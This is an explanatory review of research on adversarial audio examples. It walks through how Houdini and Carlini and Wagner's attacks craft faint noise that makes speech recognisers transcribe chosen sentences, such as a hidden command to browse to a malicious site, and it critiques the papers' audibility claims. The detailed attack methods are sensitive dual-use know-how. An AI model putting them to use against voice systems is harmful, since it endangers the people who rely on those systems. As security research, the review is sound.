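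Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, first released in November 2017, attacked models that classify how a person speaks rather than what they say. They objected to earlier attacks that altered a recording's features and then rebuilt the sound from them, because MFCCs discard so much information that rebuilding alone damages the recording. They instead changed the waveform directly, using networks that take raw samples as input.

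Their recordings came from IEMOCAP, a set of about 10,000 acted utterances by ten speakers. They cut or padded each clip to six seconds (96,000 samples) and scaled the samples to run from 0 to 1. The networks had three tasks: telling male from female speakers, telling angry from sad speech, and recognising which of four people was talking.

Gong and Poellabauer wanted to fool WaveRNN, a recurrent network that processes the frames in order, carries a summary forward, and gives its answer at the end. The gradient that measures how an early sample affects the answer has to travel back through every later frame, and it shrinks on the way. It was close to zero for roughly the first 60,000 samples, so noise computed from it would have been meaningful only near the end of the clip. Gong and Poellabauer therefore built a second network, WaveCNN, with the same early layers but no recurrence, and computed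 the noise on that. They applied the fast gradient sign method twice to each clip and tested the result on both networks.

| Task | Noise *ε* | WaveCNN errors, before and after | WaveRNN errors, before and after | Errors from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% | 50% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% | 50% |
| Speaker | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% | 75% |

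At these levels, the noise harmed WaveRNN more than the network whose gradients were used to produce it. Gong and Poellabauer attribute this transfer partly to the networks' shared early layers. The emotion classifier was nearly useless after the attack, while the gender classifier still did much better than guessing. The paper reports no error rates for random noise of the same strength, so the table does not separate the effect of designing the noise to cause errors from the effect of noise in general.

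The loudness of the noise depends on how the audio was scaled. If each clip filled the range from 0 to 1, silence was near 0.5, and a change of 0.02 was about 4% of the clip's peak amplitude, or −28 dB relative to the peak. The sign method also changes quiet samples as much as loud ones, so the noise continues through pauses, where no speech masks it.

Ten people listened to five attacked clips at *ε* = 0.02, five clips with equally strong white noise, and five clips that the researchers had rebuilt from MFCCs without any attack. They identified the emotion in every attacked clip and the gender in 98%, and they called all of the attacked clips natural, while the network's performance on attacked speech was close to chance. For the rebuilt clips, they identified the emotion in 84% and the gender in 58%, and they called only 6% natural. This supports attacking the waveform directly. It doesn't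 show that the attack noise was inaudible, because the listeners also called every clip with white noise natural. Gong and Poellabauer say that the perturbation sounds like "normal" noise.

### Giving word error rate a gradient

A small change in the sound usually doesn't change the transcript, so the word error rate is flat except where a word changes, and its gradient doesn't show how to alter the sound to cause more errors. The CTC loss has a usable gradient, but raising this loss makes the correct text less probable, and the text that replaces it may differ by only one letter.

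In July 2017, researchers at Facebook and at Bar-Ilan University in Israel proposed a way round this and named it after the escape artist. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, multiply the word error rate by a probability that varies smoothly with the sound:

$$\bar{\ell}_H = \ell(\hat{y}, y) \cdot \Pr(\gamma > \delta), \qquad \delta = g(x, y) - g(x, \hat{y})$$

Here *x* is the sound, *y* is the correct text, and *ŷ* is a rival text, normally the recogniser's output. The term *ℓ*(*ŷ*, *y*) is the word error rate of *ŷ* against *y*. The network gives each text a score *g* for that sound, and *δ* is the correct text's score minus the rival's. The random number *γ* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

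Suppose the rival text gets 40% of the words wrong. If the two texts score the same, the gap between them is 0. A normal draw exceeds 0 half the time, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. If the rival leads by one unit, the probability rises to 0.84 and the loss to about 0.34. The loss is about 0.39 if the rival leads by two units, and about 0.01 if the correct text leads by two. The loss never exceeds the word error rate, and it approaches that rate as the rival's lead grows.

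The gradient follows from the shape of the normal curve. The probability is the area under the curve to the right of *δ*, and as *δ* grows that area shrinks at a rate equal to the height of the curve at *δ*. So

$$\frac{\partial \bar{\ell}_H}{\partial g(x,y)} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\delta^2/2}\, \ell(\hat{y}, y), \qquad \frac{\partial \bar{\ell}_H}{\partial g(x,\hat{y})} = +\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\delta^2/2}\, \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

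and the derivative with respect to the score of any other text is zero. The word error rate enters as a plain number, because both texts stay fixed while the scores move. An attacker who wants errors of any kind climbs this gradient, which lowers the score of the correct text and raises the score of the rival. For a targeted attack, *y* becomes the text the attacker wants, and the attacker goes downhill.

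In a speech recogniser, the forward-backward algorithm used to compute the CTC loss scores *y* and *ŷ* by summing over the alignments of each. Backpropagation then carries the two derivatives from these scores through the network to its input.

Cisse and colleagues considered an older substitute, the probit loss, which averages the error over many copies of the network with random noise added to their parameters. This takes many passes through the network for each example, while Houdini needs only one forward and one backward pass.

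### What the formula does in practice

The word error rate has less influence on the attack than the formula suggests. Cisse and colleagues capped the noise by its largest value in the speech tests. Under such a cap, as they note, the best step for a simple approximation of the loss is the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the sign of the gradient. In Houdini's gradient, the exponential and the word error rate form a single positive factor that multiplies everything, and a positive factor changes no signs. The altered input is then

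$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x g(x, \hat{y}) - \nabla_x g(x, y)\right)$$

and the word error rate has dropped out, as long as the factor is not so tiny that the computer rounds it to zero. The same holds for a series of signed steps with a fixed rival.

If the scores are logarithms of probabilities, an attack with the CTC loss uses only the second gradient in the brackets, which pushes the sound away from the correct text. Houdini also pulls the sound towards a rival sentence. Pushing away from the correct text can make the network unsure, while the pull moves the sound towards a specific wrong answer. This would explain why Houdini did better in the speech test without the word error rate itself contributing.

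### The LibriSpeech test

The recogniser in this test resembled Deep Speech 2, Baidu's successor to Deep Speech. It had two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers that run in both directions, and one final layer. The researchers trained it on spectrograms with the CTC loss and gave it no language model. On the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of public-domain audiobooks, it got 12% of words wrong.

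The group attacked all 2,620 segments of that test set with each loss at four noise levels. The rival text was always "Forty Two", a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

| Noise *ε* | Word error rate, CTC loss | Word error rate, Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

At the smallest noise, the CTC loss added 8 points to the error rate and Houdini added 34.5. Houdini did about as much damage at 0.1 as the CTC loss did at 0.3. Since both attacks had the same limit on noise size at each level, the difference comes from the direction in which the noise pushed the network. The table has no row for random noise, so it does not show how much of the damage at 0.3 any noise of that size would have done. The paper also gives no decibel equivalent for *ε*, so these results cannot be compared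 directly with Carlini and Wagner's.

The character error rates in the same results are hard to reconcile with the word error rates. At the largest noise, Cisse and colleagues report that Houdini made 12% of characters and 96.1% of words wrong. An English word takes up five or six characters with its space, so 12% is about two wrong characters for every three words, and a wrong character normally spoils one word. Nearly every word could be wrong only if many of the errors fell on spaces, where one error can damage two words. Their sample transcript doesn't fit that pattern. The recogniser transcribed the original clip as "a great saint saint francis zaviour" and the altered one as "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir", which changes roughly two characters in five. The character error rates probably follow some other definition. The comparison between the two losses still holds, because both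 error rates rank them the same way at every noise level.

Two reviewers rated *Houdini* (2017) marginally above the acceptance threshold for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted it. In the published reviews, one wrote that fooling these models was "not totally surprising". The other thought Houdini's advantage over the ordinary training loss was clear in speech but small in the paper's two image tasks, locating people's joints and labelling the regions of a street scene.

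### Could people hear it?

Cisse and colleagues tested audibility with an ABX test. A listener hears clips A and B, one original and one altered, then clip X, a repeat of one of them, and says which one X is. Someone who hears no difference will be right about half the time. The group made 100 altered clips and recruited about 100 people, with at least nine judging each clip. They report that only 53.73% "of the adversarial examples could be distinguished" and conclude that the difference from 50% is not statistically significant.

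The noise level for this test appears only in the paragraph on the probit loss, which links the 53.73% to *ε* = 0.05. The listening result therefore applies to the noise that produced the 46.5% word error rate, not to the noise six times as large that produced the 96.1%.

Whether even the smaller claim holds depends on what 53.73% is a percentage of, and the wording leaves this unclear. As a share of clips, it would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and 53.73% would be well within the range of chance. But a share of 100 clips ought to be a whole number, which suggests a share of judgements. With 100 clips and nine people each, there were about 900 judgements, and the standard error is

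$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{900}} \approx 0.0167$$

The result is then 0.0373 / 0.0167, or about 2.2 standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce a score that high in slightly more than one test in a hundred. Each person probably judged several clips, so the judgements were not fully independent and this calculation somewhat overstates the evidence. The result suggests that listeners could sometimes hear a difference. If they guessed whenever they didn't hear one, they heard it in about 7% of trials. "Almost inaudible" is a fair description of the clips at the smallest noise, but "not distinguishable" is too strong.

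In a later ABX test, *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested 18 people on one-word commands such as "yes" and "stop". They built five fixed noises for each command, each meant to work on any recording of it, and grouped the clips by how loud the original was. Listeners were right in 35 of 36 trials with quiet originals, 33 of 36 with medium ones and 20 of 36 with loud ones. By an exact binomial test, the probability of getting 20 or more right by guessing is 0.31, so the result for loud clips is consistent with guessing. The 55.6% score for those clips is higher than the 53.73% in the Houdini test, but with only 36 trials the true rate could lie anywhere from 38% to 72%.

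Vadillo and Santana's noise was faint by the usual measure, with an average relative loudness below −40 dB for every spoken command, compared with −31 dB for Carlini and Wagner's main attack. People could still hear it in nearly every quiet or medium clip, largely because of the gaps around the word. When Vadillo and Santana compared average levels outside the spoken part, the noise was within 20 dB of the background in about half of the clips. The Houdini test gives one figure for all its clips, and such a figure can combine loud passages that hide the noise with quiet ones that expose it.

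The probit comparison also shows that the size of a change is not enough to judge whether people will hear it. With the same cap of 0.05, listeners could tell every probit clip from its original, while the changes in the other set were close to inaudible. Cisse and colleagues thought the random noise in the network's parameters had come through as white noise in the sound.

The reviewer who found Houdini's advantage clear in speech also played the audio files that came with the paper and heard "a buzzing sound", which the reviewer blamed on the step that turns a spectrogram back into a waveform. Gong and Poellabauer made a related complaint, that Houdini alters spectrograms and so has the same problem with overlapping frames that the music researchers had. The buzz is hard to reconcile with a near-chance ABX score unless the original clips in the test had gone through the same conversion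 and also buzzed, which the paper does not make clear.

### Google Voice

Cisse and colleagues then tested clips made on their own network against Google Voice, a recogniser whose inner workings they could not access. They played each clip in front of an Android phone and noted the application's transcription. The paper prints two examples.

One speaker's sentence begins "Her bearing was graceful and animated she led her son by the hand", then describes two maids walking ahead of her and ends with "silver candlesticks". Google Voice transcribed the original clip closely, with "let" for "led" and a few similar slips. Its transcript of the altered clip begins "Mary was grateful then admitted she let her son before the walks" and ends with "slice furnace filter count six". By a standard word error count, the errors rose from 5 to 20 in this 25-word sentence, and from 3 to 17 in the other example,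 a 26-word sentence about reciting a poem.

These clips were played over the air and into an unknown system, both of which were new for this kind of small noise. The evidence is thin, though, because two examples picked by the researchers do not give a success rate. The researchers do not report playing the same clip repeatedly or testing random noise of the same strength as a control, and the system already made errors on the original clips. Later experiments properly measured how often an example carries over from one recogniser to another.

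### Targets that sound unlike the original

The group also tried to make their own recogniser output particular sentences. They repeated the attack, starting each round from the altered audio of the previous one.

The attacks came closest to the target transcript when it sounded like the original. For "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was "a green thank saint frenzier" and the recogniser produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which has three of the five target words. For "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness", the target was "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness". The output was "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser", which shares only "am right" with the target. When the target sounded quite different from the original, the transcript was wrong but no closer to the target.

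Neither of the printed Houdini examples produced its target transcript exactly, and both targets were nonsense that resembled the real sentence. The attack could ruin a transcript but gave the attacker little control over what replaced it. Six months later, Carlini and Wagner still called Houdini the best targeted attack on speech recognition, but described it as limited to phrases that sound alike.

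## January 2018: making a recording transcribe as any chosen sentence

In January 2018 Carlini and Wagner, both at Berkeley, removed Houdini's restriction to similar-sounding phrases. On the web page accompanying their paper, they posted two versions of one recording. Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribes the first as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the second as "okay google browse to evil dot com", which shares hardly any sounds with the first sentence.

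Carlini and Wagner worked under the easiest conditions for an attacker, with white-box access and direct input. The recogniser was good for its day. *Adversarial attacks on modern speech-to-text*, a response on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that such systems could reach a word error rate of 6.5%, compared with about 5.8% for people, and that Mozilla's model had 120 million parameters.

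### The problem and why nobody can solve it directly

The attacker wants the quietest noise that produces an exact text. In symbols, for a recording *x* and a target text *t*,

$$\text{minimise } dB_x(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x + \delta \in [-M, M]$$

Here *C* stands for the whole recogniser, decoder included, and *M* is 32,768, the limit of a 16-bit sample.

Gradient descent can't solve this problem directly, because the condition *C*(*x* + *δ*) = *t* is either true or false. A small change in the sound almost never switches it, so there is no slope to follow.

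The usual way out, which goes back to the first work on images, is to drop the condition and charge a penalty for missing the target:

$$\text{minimise } dB_x(\delta) + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta, t)$$

The constant *c* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loudness of the noise. Ideally the loss *ℓ* would be zero or less when the recogniser outputs *t* and positive otherwise. A speech recogniser's decoder makes such a loss hard to write, so Carlini and Wagner began with the CTC loss.

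If the CTC loss is zero, the target text has probability 1 and the decoder has to output it. But the decoder can also output the target at a much higher loss, because the target only needs to be more probable than every other text. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript came out right only once the loss fell below 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The target can be the most probable text at such a low probability because the rest is spread over a vast number of near-misspellings.

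A search that keeps pushing the CTC loss towards zero therefore continues even after the recording transcribes as the chosen sentence. The noise it finds works but is louder than necessary. Carlini and Wagner accepted this flaw in the first stage of the attack and designed the second stage to address it. In a workshop talk, they called the CTC loss the only necessary change to the method for attacking images, then conceded that many details also had to go right.

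### Squared noise under a falling ceiling

One of those details was the measure of relative loudness, which depends only on the largest sample of the noise and is therefore hard to minimise by gradient descent. Suppose two samples of the noise are 500 and 499. The next step lowers only the 500 and leaves the other free to grow. If they become 499 and 500, the step after that reverses the change. Carlini and Wagner had met this problem with images, and in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* they dealt with it by penalising every value above a threshold and lowering the threshold by a tenth each time all the values fell below it.

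For sound they used a related scheme. They minimised the sum of the squares of all the noise samples, which puts pressure on every sample in proportion to its size, and imposed the peak as a hard limit:

$$\text{minimise } |\delta|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The limit *τ* caps how loud the noise can be relative to the recording. The search starts with a limit high enough that success is easy. Each time it finds noise that makes the recogniser output the target, it lowers the limit and continues from that noise. When it can no longer find noise that works within the limit, it stops and returns the last noise that worked.

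The code that Carlini and Wagner released shows roughly how quickly the limit on the noise falls, though its instructions warn that it is not the code behind the paper. It first allows the noise to reach 2,000 on the 16-bit scale and multiplies the limit by 0.8, a drop of 1.9 dB, after each success. For a recording that peaks at 20,000, the starting limit is −20 dB, and six cuts bring it to 524, or about −32 dB. If the working noise is already well below the limit, the program lowers the limit to the noise's level before making the cut. Because the program keeps looking for quieter noise after each success, the first success is rarely the best one. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), which ran the attack on a later version of DeepSpeech, therefore records both the round that first fooled the recogniser and the round that gave the best noise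 for each clip.

If *c* is too small, the search keeps the noise quiet but fails to reach the target. If it is too large, the first steps move towards the target in whatever way is easiest, and the noise ends up bigger than necessary. On handwritten digits, the two researchers had found that values under 0.1 rarely worked, while values over 1 always worked but added more distortion. Their rule for images was to use the smallest value that worked.

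They ran the gradient descent with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step for each value according to its recent gradients. They set the learning rate to 10, so each sample typically moves by up to about 10 units on the 16-bit scale per step, and they allowed at most 5,000 steps. They needed many steps because a single large one, as in the fast gradient sign method, does not reach a chosen sentence.

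Samples in a sound file have to be whole numbers, but the search works with fractions. Rounding the result could stop the recording from transcribing as the chosen sentence, so the program adds a little random noise during the search to avoid solutions that depend on exact values.

### From the loss back to the samples

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute how the loss changes with each sample. The obstacle was the MFCC step, which DeepSpeech ran as separate preprocessing before the network. Carlini and Wagner rewrote it inside the software that runs the network, so that the same automatic procedure that computes gradients for training could continue through it. If *m* stands for the features and *f* for the network's output, the chain rule gives

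$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial m} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x}$$

Training uses only the first factor and the derivatives of the network. The attack adds the last one.

The last factor can be worked out one step at a time, because the feature extraction in the released code is a chain of simple operations. The program first subtracts 0.97 times each sample from the next one, which boosts the high frequencies. It then follows the usual MFCC recipe, with windows of 512 samples that start 320 samples apart and 26 numbers per frame. Most of these operations are weighted sums, whose derivatives are just the weights, and the rest are squares and logarithms. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues developed a separate attack on a different kind of recogniser at about the same time. Their paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic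 Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), also notes that every step has a derivative, so an attacker doesn't need to invert the feature extraction.

Because the attack follows the gradient back to the audio samples, every step of the search produces a real sound, so the attacker never has to find one that matches chosen features.

The derivative of log *E* is 1/*E*, so the same added energy changes the logarithm far more in a faint band than in a strong one. Adding one unit to a band with an energy of 10 raises the natural logarithm by 0.095, while adding it to a band with an energy of 1,000 raises it by 0.001. Other things being equal, faint noise changes the features most where the recording itself is faint. But the recording also has the least sound there to hide the noise from a listener.

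Carlini and Wagner optimized all the samples of the recording together. The frame-by-frame search behind the 2016 commands suited Sphinx, which scores each frame largely by itself, but DeepSpeech's frames are more interdependent. Each frame shares 192 samples with the next, the network's input includes nine frames on either side of the current one (about 0.4 seconds in total), and its recurrent layer carries information across the whole recording.

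A frame-by-frame search would choose samples for a letter before the other samples that affect that letter had been set. When all 80,000 samples can change together, the gradient for each one adds up its effects on every frame and letter, so a sample that helps one letter and harms another ends up at a value that balances the two effects.

### Letters already won

The second stage is designed to reduce the unnecessary noise that results from using the CTC loss. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the X needs to change, to a D. But the CTC loss also falls when the recogniser becomes more confident in the A, so the search adds noise for that too.

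In earlier work on images, Carlini and Wagner had found that the worst choice of loss produced changes three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss for classifiers, and the CTC loss is its counterpart for sequences. Cross-entropy does badly partly because of the constant *c* that weights the loss. Near the original image the gradient of such a loss is tiny, so *c* must be very large to start the search moving. The gradient then grows rapidly, and the same *c* is far too large.

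Their replacement compares the target symbol with its strongest rival. For one frame, let *y*ₖ be the network's score for symbol *k*, and let *t* be the symbol the attacker wants there:

$$\ell(y, t) = \max\left(\max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\right)$$

If the target D scores 2.0 and X scores 3.5, the loss is 1.5, and the search can reduce it by raising D or lowering X. Once D reaches 3.6, with X still at 3.5, the loss is zero and stays zero however much higher D goes. The frame then contributes no gradient, so the squared-size term can shrink any noise that isn't needed to keep D ahead.

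The formula in the published paper has the two scores the other way round. As printed, it is zero while the target symbol is behind and grows as the target pulls ahead, so minimising it would work against the attacker. The explanation that follows it and the matching formula in the researchers' work on images make clear that they meant the version above. The paper is also unclear about whether *y* means probabilities or logits, the raw scores before the network converts them into probabilities. It defines the network's outputs as probabilities but later calls the loss "logit-based". In the image experiments, the version with logits succeeded every time, while the version with probabilities failed on a quarter or more of ordinary targets.

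Unlike the CTC loss, this loss requires specifying which symbol belongs in each frame. Trying every alignment of the target would take far too long, so Carlini and Wagner took the alignment from their own first stage. The CTC attack produces an example *x*₀ that transcribes as the target, and the most probable symbol in each of its frames gives an alignment *π*. The second stage holds *π* fixed and starts from the noise found in the first, *x*₀ − *x*. This is valid only if *π* shrinks to the target.

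*π* is not necessarily the best alignment. A search with a wasteful loss found it, and a quieter solution might put the letters elsewhere. The researchers gave up that possibility to make the problem small enough to solve.

They made one more change. Some letters are harder to force than others, and a single constant *c* for the whole sentence has to be large enough for the hardest. Every easy letter then gets the same heavy weighting and more noise than it needs. The second stage gives each frame *i* a constant of its own:

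$$\text{minimise } |\delta|_2^2 + \sum_i c_i \cdot \ell\left(f(x+\delta)^i, \pi_i\right) \quad \text{such that} \quad dB_x(\delta) < \tau$$

where *f*(*x* + *δ*)ⁱ is the network's output for frame *i*.

The noise became 7 dB quieter on average, dropping from −31 dB to −38 dB. That cut its peak by a factor of about 2.2, a little less than the factor of three between loss functions for images.

### Which decoder the noise fools

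The new loss allows quieter noise, but it doesn't always work against beam search. It reaches zero when the intended symbol scores highest in every frame. That is enough for greedy decoding, but beam search adds up the probabilities of different alignments and can produce another sentence.

Take two frames and an alphabet of "a" and the blank, and suppose the attacker wants the recogniser to output nothing. The alignment to aim for is blank, blank. Say the search has brought "a" down to 0.3 in both frames, which leaves the blank at 0.7. The blank leads in each frame, the second-stage loss is zero, and greedy decoding duly outputs nothing. That alignment has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The text "a" has three alignments, and together they have probability

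$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$$

A decoder that finds the most probable text outputs "a", so the attack fails. The attack fools greedy decoding once the blank's probability passes 0.5 in each frame, but to fool the better decoder that probability must pass 0.707, where its square exceeds one half. The second stage stops raising the blank's probability as soon as it passes 0.5 in each frame.

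First-stage examples do not depend on a greedy decoder in this way, because the CTC loss adds up the same alignments as beam search. When Carlini and Wagner ran their second-stage examples through beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target exactly, which counts as failure by their own rule. The −38 dB figure therefore applies only to greedy decoding, and −31 dB is the figure for the attack in general.

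### One thousand attempts

For the main test, Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. For each recording, they picked ten wrong transcripts at random as targets, requiring only that each target could fit in the clip. The recognizer outputs 50 symbols a second, so a two-second clip can produce at most 100 characters, and fewer if the text has double letters.

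The attack succeeded on all pairs. The noise had a mean relative loudness of −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 dB to −45 dB. Noise at the loud end of that interval has more than 30 times the amplitude of noise at the quiet end.

The loudness of the added noise is more informative than the 100% success rate. An attacker who can start with a high limit on loudness and report whatever noise finally works can expect to succeed nearly always, so a clip's difficulty shows up in its decibel figure. Schönherr and colleagues add that the algorithm often fails to converge and has to restart from several initial points, which makes computing times long. The attack can still reach a perfect score in the end, so the 100% establishes that it could succeed on every random pairing tested, but not that it succeeds in a single run.

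Each extra character in the target sentence added roughly 0.1 dB to the noise, so ten more characters make the noise about 12% larger and sixty more double it. A given target was easier to produce from a longer source recording. The two effects seemed to roughly cancel, although Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically.

"Any phrase" is also a wider choice than "any label" is for images, because an image classifier can output only the categories it already has. DeepSpeech outputs letters, which the attacker can string into a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data. A commenter on the Language Log post pointed out this difference within hours. It helps the attacker in one respect, because the network only has to output some letter for each fiftieth of a second and doesn't need to have learned the target sentence.

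### Fifty characters a second, and music

DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second of audio, while ordinary speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 15. Carlini and Wagner reached this maximum with added noise at a mean loudness of −18 dB relative to the original recording. The search is simpler at this rate because each output frame must hold one character of the target text, with no room for blanks or repeats. The alignment is therefore known in advance, and the second-stage loss can be used from the start.

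The Register's *Audio tweaked just 0.1% to fool speech recognition engines* (2018) said the attack could not run in real time because it processed only about 50 characters a second. That figure is the amount of text hidden in each second of audio, not the speed of the attack. The computation took far longer than the clips lasted.

The workshop talk includes a milder example. DeepSpeech transcribes the original clip as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table", which is 50 characters, and the altered clip as the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, from the best of times to the epoch of incredulity, which is 164. With the blanks that "foolishness" needs for its two double letters, the Dickens text takes up at least 166 frames, or 3.3 seconds. Nobody could say the passage that fast and be understood, but the recogniser has no built-in limit on speaking speed.

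The attack also works on recordings that contain no speech. Carlini and Wagner took five-second clips of classical music and used Common Voice sentences as targets. They kept the same method but ran the search for 20,000 steps, four times the earlier maximum, and the noise was louder, with a mean of −20 dB. One example on their web page is four seconds of a Bach cello suite. DeepSpeech outputs nothing for the original and "speech can be embedded in music" for the altered version.

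Music probably costs more because it offers nothing to reuse. A recording of speech already makes the network output letters, some of which may be the right ones in the right order, whereas the noise added to a cello has to produce every letter. (Removing letters is cheaper still, and the attack could make DeepSpeech output nothing for a spoken sentence with much quieter noise.)

The 2016 hidden commands sounded like static, which left open whether an attack could sound like something harmless. The music result partly answers that question by showing that it could, at least for this recogniser with direct input.

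### What "99.9% similar" means

According to the paper's abstract, the altered waveform is "over 99.9% similar" to the original. The figure was widely repeated, and The Register described the waveform as changed "by 0.1 per cent". The paper never defines the figure. The most likely interpretation is that it comes from converting the paper's decibel measurements into power instead of amplitude. The ratio of the peak powers is the square of the ratio of the peak amplitudes.

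| Case | Relative loudness | Noise peak as share of recording's peak | Same, as power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, quiet end of 95% interval | −45 dB | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| Speech, second stage, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% | 0.016% |
| Speech, first stage, mean | −31 dB | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| Music, mean | −20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| 50 characters a second, mean | −18 dB | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Speech, loud end of 95% interval | −15 dB | 17.8% | 3.2% |

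At −31 dB, the noise has 0.08% of the recording's peak power, so "over 99.9% similar" fits. In amplitude, the noise is 2.8% of the recording, and the same calculation gives "97% similar". Both figures are correct, but most people who hear that a waveform has changed by 0.1% will picture the line moving by a thousandth of its height. That would be noise at −60 dB. In a recording that peaks at 20,000, noise at −60 dB changes the waveform by up to 20 units, while noise at −31 dB changes it by up to 560.

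Even in terms of power, the claim holds only for noise quieter than −30 dB. That includes the average spoken example but not the music, the clips with the densest text, or the louder part of the main test.

Carlini and Wagner call the noise "nearly inaudible", but they ran no listening study. Their printed evidence is a plot of an original waveform overlaid with the altered one, with noise at −30 dB. The two lines are almost impossible to tell apart. But the plot covers only 500 samples, or 31 milliseconds, and a 3% difference in the height of a curve is easy to miss by eye, whether or not a listener would hear it.

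The web page describes the difference between the "evil dot com" pair as subtle but audible on close listening. The Gradient's coverage went further, describing noise lowered "until it is too quiet for a human to hear". Houdini's examples had at least been tested on listeners, and Vadillo and Santana's listeners could often hear noise fainter than Carlini and Wagner's average.

Noise can be much louder relative to part of a sentence than relative to the clip as a whole. Suppose the last syllable of a phrase peaks at 2,000 in a recording that peaks at 20,000. Noise that reaches 560 during that syllable is 28% of the syllable's peak, or about −11 dB, while the figure for the whole clip is still −31 dB. Schönherr and colleagues made this kind of objection in general terms. Carlini and Wagner had borrowed their limit on the noise from work on images, and it doesn't account for what people can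 hear.

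## 2018 to 2021: what the small-noise results showed about recognisers

Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that speech recognisers are brittle, meaning that they work despite ordinary noise but fail on quieter noise chosen to cause errors. Both claims need evidence, because if any faint hiss ruined DeepSpeech's transcripts, the attack would only confirm that DeepSpeech was a poor recogniser.

### Random noise against chosen noise

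The control experiment is to add random noise as loud as the crafted noise and count the recogniser's errors. Most of the first papers, including the one by Cisse and colleagues, lacked this control.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) tested a crafted noise on DeepSpeech, with uniform random noise of the same peak as a control. Either noise counted as successful on a clip if it changed more than half of the transcript's characters. At a peak of 100 on the 16-bit scale, about 42 dB below the speech, the crafted noise succeeded on 56% of unseen clips according to the paper's table and 65% according to its text. Random noise succeeded far less often, though the paper shows its results only as a curve. The crafted noise was at a disadvantage because the same noise had to work on every recording.

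Yang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Closed-model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling*, compared random and crafted noise at the same loudness on three newer recognisers. They used audiobook clips, with noise at about a third of the amplitude of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB). Random noise raised the word error rate by about 0.4 percentage points, while noise crafted against each recogniser raised it by 23 points on average. Anyone would hear noise that loud, so the comparison isn't evidence about inaudible attacks, but it does separate the effect of crafting the noise from the effect of its volume.

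Crafted noise can do damage similar to that of far louder random noise. One recogniser tested in Olivier and Raj's *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) got 2.4% of words wrong on clean audiobooks. White noise as loud as the speech raised that to 89.1%, while crafted noise with about 1/56 of the amplitude (35 dB less) raised it to 75.9%.

*Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) attributes the harmlessness of small random noise to its lack of direction. Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic gives an idea of how much direction could matter. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so noise added to it is a vector in 80,000 dimensions. Typically only 1/√80,000 of a random vector's length, or about 1/283, lies along any direction picked beforehand. If the loss changed linearly, random noise would need about 283 times the amplitude, or 49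 dB more, to change it as much as perfectly aimed noise. Olivier and Raj measured a smaller gap, as one would expect, because loud random noise also drowns out the speech.

### One step in the best direction

Real recognisers are not straight lines, and Carlini and Wagner tested how far they depart from one. They tried the fast gradient sign method on DeepSpeech with a chosen sentence as the target. If *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the CTC loss with respect to sample *i*, then close to the original recording

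$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The method's step gives the lowest value of that sum for any noise with the same peak. If the approximation held at every distance, no other noise with that peak could lower the loss more.

Carlini and Wagner plotted the loss along two routes of equal length from the original recording, one straight to an adversarial example that their long search had already found and the other in the fast gradient sign direction. Near the recording, the loss fell faster along the fast gradient route, but then it levelled off. Along the route to the known example, the loss kept falling until it was below 10 and the transcript became the target. The two curves cross, which could not happen if the loss were linear over that distance.

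"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attributes the failure of single-step targeted attacks to the MFCC computation and the many rounds of DeepSpeech's recurrent layer. For example, adding energy to a faint frequency band changes the logarithm in the MFCC step a lot at first, but much less once noise has filled the band. The gradient is computed while the band is still faint, so a single large step keeps relying on it after it is no longer accurate.

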